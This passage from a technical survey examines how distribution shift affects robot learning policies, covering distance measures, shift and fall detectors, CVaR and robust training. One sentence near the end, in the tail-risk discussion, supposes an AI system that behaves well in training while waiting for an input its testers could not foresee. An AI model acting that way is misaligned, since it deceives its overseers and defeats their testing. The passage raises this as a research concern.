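Here X follows P, Y follows Q, d is the distance between two outcomes, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them.

Suppose that all the ground in training is flat, and that a tenth of the ground in deployment slopes at 10 degrees. The total variation distance between the two distributions of angles is 0.1. The KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the training distribution is infinite, because the slope has zero probability in training. The Wasserstein distance is 1 degree, because a tenth of the ground differs by 10 degrees. If the slope steepens to 30 degrees, only the Wasserstein distance changes, to 3 degrees.

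### The simulation lemma

A distance is useful for measuring risk only if it limits how much performance can change. A standard result, the simulation lemma, gives such a limit for total variation. Let P be the transition dynamics in training and P′ those in use, and suppose that for every state and action their total variation is at most e. The reward depends on the state and action, lies between 0 and R, and is the same in both settings. Let V(s) and V′(s) be the expected discounted return of one fixed policy from state s in training and in use. Then

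|V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ γeR / (1 − γ)²

To prove it, compare the two returns one step at a time. The immediate rewards are equal and cancel, which leaves

V(s) − V′(s) = γ E[ Σ (P − P′) V(s′) + Σ P′ (V(s′) − V′(s′)) ]

where the average is over the policy's actions and the sums are over next states s′. No return can exceed R/(1 − γ), so moving a share e of the probability changes the average of V by at most eR/(1 − γ). This limits the sum that contains P − P′. The other sum is at most D, the largest difference between V and V′ at any state. Together these give

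D ≤ γeR / (1 − γ) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma.

The limit is loose when the robot plans far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. If e is 0.001, the return can change by at most 9.9. Once e passes about 0.01, the limit exceeds 100, which is more than the return could change anyway.

### The same distance at 0.1 and 30 degrees

In a deterministic simulator, each state-action pair leads to exactly one next state. Any tilt changes that state, so the next-state distributions with and without the tilt have no outcome in common. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, whether the tilt is 0.1 degrees or 30 degrees.

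If the controller of the 15-kilogram robot from the worked example acts 50 times a second, a slope of angle α changes the robot's speed by g sin α / 50 in one step. The last two columns of the table add a random force with a standard deviation of 5 newtons to every step, which spreads out the possible next speeds.

| Slope | Total variation, no noise | KL, no noise | Wasserstein distance (m/s) | Total variation, with noise | KL, with noise |
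|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 1 | infinite | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 5° | 1 | infinite | 0.017 | 0.80 | 3.3 |
| 30° | 1 | infinite | 0.098 | 1.00 | 108 |

Noise makes total variation and KL grow gradually with the slope, but their values then depend on how much noise the designer chose. The lemma remains uninformative because, at 0.1 degrees with e at 0.02, its bound on the change in return is about 200, while the largest possible return is 100. That slope actually slows a robot with a gain of 90 by 3 millimetres per second.

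The result also depends on how the engineer defines the state. If the state includes the shape of the ground, a slope changes only the starting state, so e is zero and the lemma does not cover the shift.

The Wasserstein distance increases with the tilt, as a measure of risk should, but it is the same for every policy. At 5 degrees it is 0.017 metres per second per step whatever the gain, although the robot with a gain of 90 climbs at 0.67 metres per second and the robot with a gain of zero slides backwards. The distance also doesn't depend on whether a change helps or hurts. Raising a floor's friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.8 gives the same distance as lowering it to 0.4.

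A version of the lemma accounts for the policy through L, a bound on how much V changes per unit change in the state. The same proof then limits the change in return to γLW/(1 − γ), where W is the largest Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions. For a walking robot, L can be enormous, because two nearly identical states may lie on either side of the point where the robot can no longer catch itself. Finding L near that point requires knowing where the robot falls, which the distance was meant to predict.

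A large distance between training and deployment may also have no effect on how a robot walks. Repainting a floor changes every camera image of it, so the total variation distance between the old and new images can be 1, the maximum. A blind policy receives no images, so it walks exactly as before.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concludes that there is "no general monotonic relationship" between an unspecified distributional distance and catastrophe risk from AI, so a larger distance does not always mean more risk. It notes that a change confined to rare but consequential cases can matter even when aggregate performance stays stable. The argument is conceptual, but it applies well to slopes. If one deployment episode in a thousand includes a slope, the total variation distance from flat-ground training is 0.001, whether the slope is a wheelchair ramp or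 a crater wall. The lemma also limits only the average return, whereas CVaR measures the worst cases.

### A score for recovery after a shift

The alternative is to run the policy under the new conditions and measure what happens. The shift adaptation score of Wibowo and colleagues does this for an agent that keeps learning after a shift. It begins by rescaling performance, such as the success rate, so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. It then combines several quantities:

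- Z_pre and Z_post, the average performance in a period before the shift and a period after it
- Z_min and Z_end, the lowest performance after the shift and the performance at the end of the period
- T, the time the agent takes to regain a chosen target, as a fraction of the period after the shift; T is 1 if the agent needs to recover and never reaches the target, and 0 if it has no need to recover

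The averages before and after the shift go into one figure,

Z_final = Z_post + (Z_pre − Z_post) · (1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)

and the score is

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / ( 1 + T · (1 − (Z_end − Z_min)) · (1 − Z_end) )

The denominator penalizes slow recovery, but less so if the agent's performance rises far above its lowest point or ends near the top. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 0.95 before a shift and 0.60 after it. The rate falls as low as 0.30, ends at 0.85 and never regains a target of 0.90. Z_final is then 0.70, the numerator 0.77, the denominator 1.07 and the score 0.72.

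Wibowo and colleagues tested the score in a simulated 30-by-30 grid, where an agent with a limited view has to reach a goal and avoid ten obstacles. They compared A2C and PPO, which learn from fresh experience, with DQN, which stores and reuses past experience. Each agent trained for 400 episodes, and one part of the interaction changed after episode 250. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Part that changed | The change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
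|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | View shifts by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | Computer rounds the network's outputs | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles begin to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | Smaller prize for the goal, higher charge for each move | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

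The algorithms' ranking depends on what changed. DQN scored highest and PPO lowest when the obstacles began to move, and the order reversed when the view shifted. An engineer who tested only one kind of change would pick whichever algorithm suited it. Scores varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between algorithms are small by comparison. The large gaps for moving obstacles are therefore more convincing than the narrow ones for rounded outputs.

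The score also reflects how much each agent had learned before the shift. At that point, DQN was succeeding in about 96 percent of episodes and PPO in only 73 percent. After the rounding began, PPO's average success rate rose to 81 percent, most likely because it was still learning the task.

A robot with a frozen policy doesn't learn after it walks onto a ramp, so there is no recovery to measure. For this case, Wibowo and colleagues recommend comparing performance under the old and new conditions and separately measuring immediate impact, which is the difference between the last result before the shift and the first one after it. In their experiment, immediate impact stayed between −0.020 and 0.004, even for shifts that later cut the success rate by half. They calculated each success rate over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single episode could change it by at most 0.02. The measure would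 be more informative with many separate trials on each side of the shift. For example, if the Go2 with the unrandomized policy never fell on level sand, its nine falls in ten on the incline would give an immediate impact of −0.9.

### Following performance over many episodes

An agent's average return can hide a decline in its performance. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* with three imaginary agents whose returns all average 10 while conditions steadily worsen. One agent's return stays steady, another's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and finishes lowest. They therefore recommend plotting a trained agent's return episode by episode.

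When the experimenter controls the shift, they run the agent twice from the same random seeds and introduce the shift halfway through one of the runs. In a deterministic simulator, the two runs are identical up to that point, so the undisturbed run shows what would have happened without the shift. The effect is the difference between the two changes in return:

effect = (shifted run after − before) − (undisturbed run after − before)

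If the return falls from 100 to 60 in the shifted run and from 100 to 95 in the undisturbed one, the shift accounts for a loss of 35 points. Adding up this loss over all later episodes gives the shift's cumulative effect on return.

An experimenter who cannot control the shift extends the trend in each agent's returns 100 episodes ahead and draws a 99 percent prediction interval around the forecast. One agent counts as significantly better than another only if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap.

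The two methods can rank agents differently. Fujimoto and colleagues altered the images in Atari games to mislead the agents' networks. When they altered every image after the halfway point, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse. When they altered images at random, PPO's forecasts were higher than A2C's, though the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. PPO seems to have recovered between attacks, which a test with constant attacks cannot show.

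In a simulated power grid run by five cooperating agents, researchers replaced some of the agents with others trained in a separate group. Replacing one or two made little difference, but replacing three sharply reduced performance. Replacing just one with an untrained agent reduced it even more. The number of agents replaced, a simple measure of distance, would have ranked these last two cases in the wrong order.

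Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for randomness in the environment. On real sand, no two crossings are identical, so a run cannot be repeated exactly without the disturbance. Plotting performance is still useful for walking robots if the horizontal axis shows the slope instead of the episode number. Tests of Cassie plotted this way showed that the blind policy sped up well before it began to fail.

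### Detecting a harmful shift from a few trials

Robot operators often do not know that conditions have changed. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) present a detector that responds only to changes that make the robot perform worse. They score each run with a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed grasp, and define a harmful shift as a rise in the policy's average cost.

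Their method begins in training, with a technique that yields a ceiling C on the policy's true average cost under the training conditions. The ceiling is the average cost over the training examples plus a margin, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. In use, the robot makes n runs with an average cost A, and the detector reports a harmful shift if

A − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) > C

The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of runs. The chance of a false alarm is at most δ plus the small chance that the ceiling is wrong.

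For a robot arm trained to grasp mugs, the ceiling was 0.1, with a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Farid and colleagues set the total false-alarm rate at 5 percent and replaced the mugs with bowls. The detector reported a shift after four grasps in simulation and three with a physical arm.

The same formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a shift in a walking robot. If a policy had a guaranteed fall rate of at most 10 percent in training, two falls in its first two crossings of a slope would be just enough to report a shift. Smaller changes take far more runs to detect, with 18 needed when the observed fall rate is 30 percentage points above the guaranteed maximum and 161 when it is 10 points above. The robot also has to fall before the detector can register a failure, so Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs (here, predicted falls) in future work.

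In one of their drone experiments, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the drone's average cost. Two established detectors, which measure unfamiliarity from the output of the drone's network, flagged 100 and 98.6 percent of the test sets, while the cost-based detector flagged 0.1 percent.

They also tested a physical drone in wind from a fan. The wind pushed steadily on the drone but did not show in its depth images, much as a slope exerts a steady force that a blind robot cannot see. The detector reported a shift at the strongest setting, about 5 metres per second, because the drone flew closer to obstacles.

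A later, extended version of the method also limits the miss rate, but it doesn't count an output of "unknown" as a miss. The detector can output "harmful shift", "no harmful shift" or "unknown", and a miss occurs only when it outputs "no harmful shift" and there is one. In ten flights through narrower gaps between real obstacles, the evidence was too weak for the detector to report a shift. An operator who needs protection would therefore have to treat "unknown" as a warning.

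### Alarms during a single run

Other detectors are designed to raise an alarm before a run fails. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) developed one for robots that learn from demonstrations and tested it on tasks such as stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. It measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are compared with those in successful runs, and how much the policy's next movements vary when they are sampled repeatedly for the same observation. An unfamiliar observation may be harmless, and the movements may vary because there are several good options, so the standard version raises an alarm only when both measures are high.

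The results show how much the error rates depend on the alarm rule. The rules in the rows differ in how they combine the two signals and set the thresholds.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures missed | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | Separate for each moment of the run | 9% | 35% |
| Both signals high | Band around the typical course of a run | 28% | 16% |
| Both signals high | Constant | 41% | 13% |
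| Either signal high | Constant | 7% | 57% |
| Either signal high | Band around the typical course of a run | 2% | 82% |

The rule that misses 9 percent of failures raises the alarm, on average, 30 percent of the way through the maximum run length. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns against judging a detector by speed alone, because one that flags every run immediately is fast but useless.

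Even that rule would produce mostly false alarms for a reliable robot. If 5 percent of runs fail, 1,000 runs contain 50 failures, of which the detector catches about 45. It also flags about 330 of the 950 successful runs, so only 12 percent of its alarms are correct. This may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses the robot, but not if a person has to check the robot each time.

Römer and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that uses past successes to limit false alarms. In a simple version, the engineer records the highest score from each successful run and sets the threshold so that about 90 percent of those scores fall below it. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the recorded ones, so it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm about one time in ten. They had only ten past runs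 for each physical task, and with that many, the lowest false-alarm rate this argument can guarantee is 1 in 11.

The guarantee assumes that the new runs come from the same conditions as the old ones, and a distributional shift violates that assumption. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same assumption in its proof, and *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) cautions that the guarantee does not necessarily hold when the deployment distribution changes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats its error level as approximate for another reason: it omits the correction for a small number of calibration runs.

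The table shows a sign of this problem in the two stricter rules, which flagged 13 and 16 percent of successful runs, although Römer and colleagues aimed for false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 percent. Some of those runs succeeded under unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also weakened the guarantee by using the same runs to train the detector and set its thresholds. They offer no guarantee on missed failures, because that would require examples of failure.

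### Predicting a fall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant recent detector for walking robots, a fall predictor built for the Unitree G1 humanoid. When a fall looks unavoidable, a second policy takes over to turn the body and protect the head and hands.

The predictor is a small network with a memory of recent readings of the pelvis's tilt and rotation rate and every joint's position and speed. Meng and colleagues trained it on about 65,000 simulated walks disturbed by pushes, slips, trips, delays, sensor errors and altered joints. They labelled the first two thirds of each recording as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling. They excluded the part in between from training because its labels would have been uncertain.

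The predictor wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of stable states and gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds when the last 0.2 seconds were labelled as falling. Labelling the last 0.4 seconds instead raised the average warning to 0.70 seconds and the false-alarm rate to 0.16 percent. Meng and colleagues do not report how many falls the predictor missed.

The predictor checks the robot 50 times a second, so a false alarm rate of 0.06 percent would mean one about every 33 seconds of stable walking if false alarms were spread evenly. They probably cluster around stumbles, which were common in the simulated walks. The predictor raised no false alarms in push tests on the physical robot, though the number of tests is not given. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) also reports no false alarms, for a two-legged robot whose task was to stand still.

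The Go2 on the sandy incline fell within a couple of seconds of stepping onto the slope, so a warning of 0.41 seconds could come in time to soften such a fall. But a fall predictor would not have flagged the robot that stopped halfway, because that robot never fell.

The predictor can also suffer from distributional shift. Meng and colleagues had to retrain it when they gave the robot a policy with a different gait. They also state that their whole system is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground. One of the predictor's inputs is the pelvis's tilt relative to gravity, so it could misclassify a robot that leans with a steep slope as one that is starting to fall.

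## Measuring the worst cases and the limit of doing so

The distance between training and deployment conditions is the same for every policy, so it cannot show how badly a particular robot will do. A risk measure instead turns the losses a policy might incur, and their probabilities, into one number.

### From the average to the worst case

Let Z be the loss in a randomly chosen case. The expected loss, E[Z], is the average over all cases, and the worst case is the largest loss that has any probability. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between them. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, or as a formula,

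CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[ max(Z − w, 0) ] / α }

The w that gives the minimum is the threshold at which the worst cases begin. CVaR equals the expected loss at α = 1 and approaches the worst-case loss as α shrinks towards zero.

In this invented example, flat ground makes up 90 percent of a robot's training terrain, 5-degree slopes 8 percent and 10-degree slopes 2 percent. The trained policy falls in 1 percent of episodes on flat ground, 5 percent on the 5-degree slopes and 50 percent on the 10-degree slopes. The table gives the CVaR of the fall rate across these terrains.

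| α | Ground that makes up the worst cases | CVaR of the fall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of it | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | Both slopes and some of the flat | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | Both slopes | 14% |
| 0.05 | The 10-degree slope and some of the 5-degree slope | 23% |
| 0.02 or less | The 10-degree slope only | 50% |

The average of 2.3 percent hides the 10-degree slope almost completely, and a small α exposes it.

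The result depends on what counts as a case, which here is a type of ground. If each case were a single episode, with a loss of 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, CVaR would be 23 percent at α = 0.1 and 100 percent at α = 0.02, because the worst 2 percent of episodes are all falls. At a small enough α, this version would reach 100 percent for any robot that ever falls, so it would give little information about the ground.

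### Rules for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose six axioms that any sensible risk measure should obey. They imagine a government agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs of operation. The risk is the size of that deposit.

| Axiom | What it requires of the deposit |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit |
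| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than their two separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, they need exactly the sum |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same probability of each cost need the same deposit |

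Expected loss, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six, but two popular measures do not. One adds the variance of the costs to their mean. Suppose that four disturbances are equally likely, and that one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under them while another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is never higher than the second's, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44 because the first controller's costs vary more. A robot that minimized this measure would therefore choose the second controller.

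The other is value at risk, the threshold that costs exceed with probability at most α. It ignores how large the costs beyond the threshold are. In an example with α = 0.3, a controller with a 20 percent chance of costing ten billion has a lower value at risk than one that never costs more than 3. In 2014, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

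Every measure that satisfies the six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels of α. An agency could, for example, give equal weight to the expected loss and to CVaR at α = 0.1, which would give the robot a score of about 8 percent. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that all six axioms suit every task. Subadditivity rewards spreading risk across separate tasks, but a humanoid cannot control its torso and its gaze separately.

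The more serious objection is that the axioms restrict how an agency combines probabilities and losses but do not supply the right probabilities. In the worked example, the robots with gains of 0 and 90 have identical costs on flat ground. If the agency's probabilities come from flat ground, law invariance requires the same deposit for both robots, although one of them slides backwards on a 5-degree slope.

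### Reweighting the training conditions

CVaR does offer some protection against wrong probabilities. Its dual form, an equivalent definition, is

CVaR_α(Z) = max { E_Q[Z] : dQ/dP ≤ 1/α }

P is the training distribution, Q is any other distribution, and dQ/dP is the probability of a condition under Q divided by its probability under P. CVaR is therefore the largest expected loss under any distribution that makes no condition more than 1/α times as common as in training.

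At α = 0.1, the limit is a factor of ten. The worst reweighting raises the 10-degree slope from 2 to 20 percent of the ground and the 5-degree slope from 8 to 80 percent, which leaves no flat ground. The expected fall rate is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 percent, as in the table. Guarding against the worst tenth of training conditions is the same as guarding against every site where no condition is more than ten times as common as in training.

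This can change which policy training selects. In the earlier example, ramps make up 1 percent of training. The fragile policy earns 100 on flat ground and 0 on ramps, while the robust policy earns 98 on both, so the fragile policy has the higher average over all conditions. Over the worst fraction α of conditions, the fragile policy averages 100 − 1/α, as long as α is at least 0.01, and the robust policy still averages 98. The robust policy therefore scores higher whenever α is below 0.5.

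*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) illustrates the same effect in statistical prediction. In its example, 10 percent of the training data has a large shift in a direction in which the rest does not shift. The standard method covers this rare shift only if the analyst increases its general protection setting at least tenfold, while CVaR at α = 0.1 covers it without an increase.

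Rajeswaran, who led the 2017 study of narrow walkers, had already applied the idea to simulated robots. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained a one-legged hopper while varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The mass, for example, averaged 6 and ranged from 3 to 9. Each round drew 240 versions of the hopper and ran one episode with each. The first 100 rounds updated the policy using every episode, and the last 100 used only the episodes with the lowest returns. Using only the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable, because the policy first needed examples of good hopping.

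They then tested the policies on a grid of settings. A return above about 2,500 roughly means the hopper kept moving forward for the whole episode without falling.

| Episodes used in the last 100 rounds | Mean return | Median return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with a single version of the hopper | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 |
| All, with varied hoppers | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 3,430 | 1,196 |
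| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 3,362 | 1,833 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 |

Varying the hopper during training nearly doubled the mean return. Training on only the worst tenth of episodes then lowered the mean by 5 percent but more than doubled the 10th percentile, so the hopper stayed up in at least nine tests out of ten. Using the worst twentieth gave a lower mean and a lower 10th percentile than using the worst tenth, perhaps because only 12 episodes remained for each update.

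### Model errors over a whole episode

An error in a simulator's physics can affect every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) relates CVaR to such errors by considering an opponent who multiplies the probabilities of the next states at each step by chosen factors. The product of these factors along any path through the episode may not exceed a budget η. The paper proves that the largest expected loss the opponent can cause equals the CVaR of the total loss at α = 1/η.

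At α = 0.1, the opponent can make one unlucky event ten times as likely, or make an unlucky event at each of 500 steps about 0.5 percent more likely. Standard robust control is much harsher because it allows the worst change at every step.

This kind of budget covers bursts of bad luck better than a steady slope. Suppose the 15-kilogram robot trains on flat ground with a random force of 5 newtons that changes 50 times a second. On a 1-degree slope, a typical sequence of speeds is more probable than on flat ground, and the ratio of the two probabilities grows by a factor of about 1.14 with each step. The ratio passes ten after 18 steps, or about a third of a second, so CVaR at α = 0.1 does not cover even this gentle slope for long.

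Chow and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle that crosses a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. In 5 percent of moves, the vehicle goes to a random neighbouring cell. They planned one route for the lowest expected cost and another for the lowest CVaR at α = 0.11. They then moved each obstacle by one cell with a probability of one half. In 400 runs, the first plan failed more than 120 times and the second failed 5 times. The successful routes under the second plan had a 4 percent higher cost.

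The theorem does not strictly cover this test, because a collision in a cell that was free on the original map had zero probability. The plan still succeeded because the random moves made it risky to pass close to an obstacle, so the plan kept a margin wide enough to avoid obstacles that shifted by one cell. In a lava world without random moves, a route beside the lava never fails in training, so CVaR would not penalize it for being close to the lava.

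*DiffCVaR* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a simulated robot that combines reinforcement learning with a CVaR-based safety rule. With more obstacles than in training, the robot succeeded in 88 percent of runs, compared with 42 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. With larger obstacles, the figures were 95 and 50 percent. However, the robot took two to three times as long to cross. A CVaR rule without the learned part did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the risk measure alone does not explain the gain.

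Applying CVaR to a whole episode can also lead to decisions that reverse as the episode unfolds. Suppose a robot takes one of two paths with equal probability. The first path always costs 0, while the second costs 10 with a probability of one third and −10 (a gain) otherwise. At α = 2/3, the CVaR is 0 on either path, but before the robot knows which path it will take, the CVaR is 2.5. An operator who accepts only risks of 0 or less would reject the trip at the start, yet accept it once the path was known, whichever path it was. Majumdar and Pavone recommend avoiding such reversals by applying the measure anew at each step, although the resulting number is harder to interpret.

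### Why a 20-degree slope never enters

The support of a distribution is the set of conditions to which it gives nonzero probability. If a 20-degree slope is outside the support of P, then Q can give it a probability of at most 0 × 1/α, which is zero. In the example with three kinds of ground, the slope therefore never enters the calculation at any α, whether the robot would fall on it in 5 percent of episodes or in all of them. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) makes the general point that multiplying probabilities affects only events whose probability is not already zero.

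If all the training ground is flat and has a fall rate of 1 percent, the CVaR of the fall rate across terrains is 1 percent at every α, so lowering α to be careful gives the same reassuring number. Training on the worst cases cannot help either, because the policy that earns 100 on flat ground beats the one that earns 98 at every α.

A CVaR computed from the wrong distribution can also be further from the truth than an average. Suppose 1 percent of the ground in use slopes at 20 degrees and the robot falls there in 95 percent of episodes. The true average fall rate is then 1.9 percent instead of 1 percent, but the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10.4 percent instead of 1 percent, an error ten times as large. *RAMAC* (2025) proves a limit of this form for policies that learn from stored data, showing that a mismatch in the actions can change CVaR by at most an amount proportional to 1/α.

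Giving the slope a tiny probability does not help much. If the training angles follow a bell curve centred on level ground with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, about 6 slopes in 100,000 are steeper than 20 degrees. At α = 0.1, reweighting can raise their share to at most 0.06 percent. A much smaller α would give them more weight, but measuring the fall rate on them would take hundreds of thousands of episodes.

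### Allowing for conditions that training left out

To include the 20-degree slope, someone has to add information that the training distribution lacks. One way is to limit how far conditions may move instead of how much their probabilities may grow, which is what the Wasserstein distance measures. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how to train a policy this way. For every state s and action a, training considers all distributions P of the next state s′ within a distance δ of the simulator's own distribution P₀, and chooses the action with the best result under the worst of them:

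V(s) = max over a of min over W(P, P₀) ≤ δ of { R(s, a) + γ E_P[V(s′)] }

R is the reward and V(s) is the worst-case return from state s. The same idea applies to a distribution of slopes. If all the training ground is flat and δ is 1 degree, a tenth of the deployment ground may slope at 10 degrees, or a twentieth at 20 degrees. If the robot's fall rate is 50 percent on 10-degree slopes and 95 percent on 20-degree slopes, its expected fall rate rises from 1 percent to 5.9 percent in the first case and 5.7 percent in the second. The calculation now includes the slopes, but the engineer has to supply their fall rates because flat-ground training does not provide them.

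The engineer must also choose δ and how to measure distance. In the worked example, a 10-degree slope changes the robot's speed by 0.034 metres per second at each step, so a δ of that size includes the slope. But this δ also allows a disturbance that changes direction at every step, which may make the policy more cautious than any real slope requires. To measure distance for a full walker, the engineer must decide how many degrees of joint angle count as much as one metre per second. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying a risk measure to every model within a given Wasserstein distance of a reference model.

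Even a limit that includes unfamiliar states may not teach the robot what to do in them. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove this using an environment with one good state and one bad state. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. In use, it may land in the bad state, where one of two actions is more likely to take it back. Because the agent never tries either action there during training, no learning method can reliably choose the right one, however long it trains.

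They give two ways out. The first is a simulator that can start the agent in any state, as the varied starts for simulated walkers did. The second is to assume a known worst outcome with a value of zero, such as a fall that ends the episode when rewards are never negative. If changes in total variation of up to ρ are allowed at each step, the worst-case value becomes

(1 − ρ) × (average value over the worst 1 − ρ of familiar outcomes)

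This amounts to a chance ρ of total loss at every step, plus a CVaR over outcomes seen in training. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, even ρ = 0.001 gives a 39 percent chance of total loss within ten seconds. It also makes every unfamiliar state as bad as a fall, so training does not reward the robot for learning to recover on a slope.

The simplest remedy is to add slopes to the training distribution. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) reports that changing the training data gave more robust results than using a risk-sensitive training objective. But to change the data, engineers need a simulator whose conditions they can adjust and enough expertise to choose useful changes.

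Training doesn't always have to include the exact condition the robot will face. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the hopper's torso mass at 6 while varying the other three settings, and the policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training varied the mass too. They also used runs on the target robot to update the simulator's distribution of settings. Starting from a poor guess about mass and friction, they had a good policy after 11 episodes on the target. The update multiplies each setting's earlier probability by how well it fits the new data, so it can correct a wrong mass but can't add a slope that started with zero probability.

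### Stress tests and predictions

A stress test runs the policy under a condition chosen because it might cause failure. If engineers find a 95 percent fall rate at 20 degrees, they can shift a 1 percent share from flat ground to that slope, which raises CVaR at α = 0.1 from 14 to 23 percent. They choose that share by judgement. The test also depends on someone having thought of the condition and on the simulator or test bed reproducing it well.

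In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of such tests without running them. They used two policies for a robot arm that grasps objects, each of which succeeded in about 65 percent of ordinary trials. They edited the robot's camera images with an image generator to show twelve changes, such as blue lighting, a laptop on the table or a different table height. They then measured how far each edited image was from the training images, using the policy network's internal representations of both. They set a distance threshold that about 35 percent of ordinary images exceeded, to match the ordinary failure rate. The share of edited images beyond that threshold was the predicted failure rate.

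More than 500 trials with the real arm tested the predictions. The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, and the predictions ranked the changes fairly well. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10 percent, while a person standing near the table made little difference. The method had correctly predicted that table height would matter more. About an hour of extra demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to lower success most then multiplied the success rate under those changes by two to seven.

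The method assumes that the policy will fail on images that are unusual for it. It also works only for visible changes, and Majumdar and colleagues note that it would miss a heavier object that looks the same. A blind walking policy has no images to edit, so predicting its falls on a slope would require simulated sensor readings, which require a model of the slope.

Some failures are too rare for any test to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating their probability from the structure of the network. If a catastrophic output required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each were independently active on one input in a hundred, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, too low for any feasible number of samples to include an example. One version of the method approximates the activity in each layer with a bell curve and calculates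 how that curve changes from layer to layer. In experiments up to that point, these methods had not beaten importance sampling, an established technique that samples rare cases more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

The estimates apply to a fixed distribution of inputs, and the Alignment Research Center warns that after a shift they may be "highly uninformative" about what happens in practice. It suggests adding noise to the training inputs, or treating the process testers use to invent difficult inputs as a distribution. But noise broad enough to include every failure produces mostly unrealistic inputs, and testers may be unable to produce the input that causes a failure. An AI system that deliberately behaved well in training might even wait for an input that it could predict but the testers could not.

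Physics can provide information about slopes without trials on them. The downhill pull is mg sin α at every angle, so the worked example's formula gives the robot's speed at 20 degrees from measurements on the flat. The friction and tipping limits identify slopes on which a robot cannot stand in a given position. These calculations assume that the model includes everything that matters at the new angle. They are also better at ruling slopes out than at showing that a policy can climb them. The worked example's limit of 33 degrees for a gain of 90 is far above the 13 degrees that Wang and colleagues' best controller managed.
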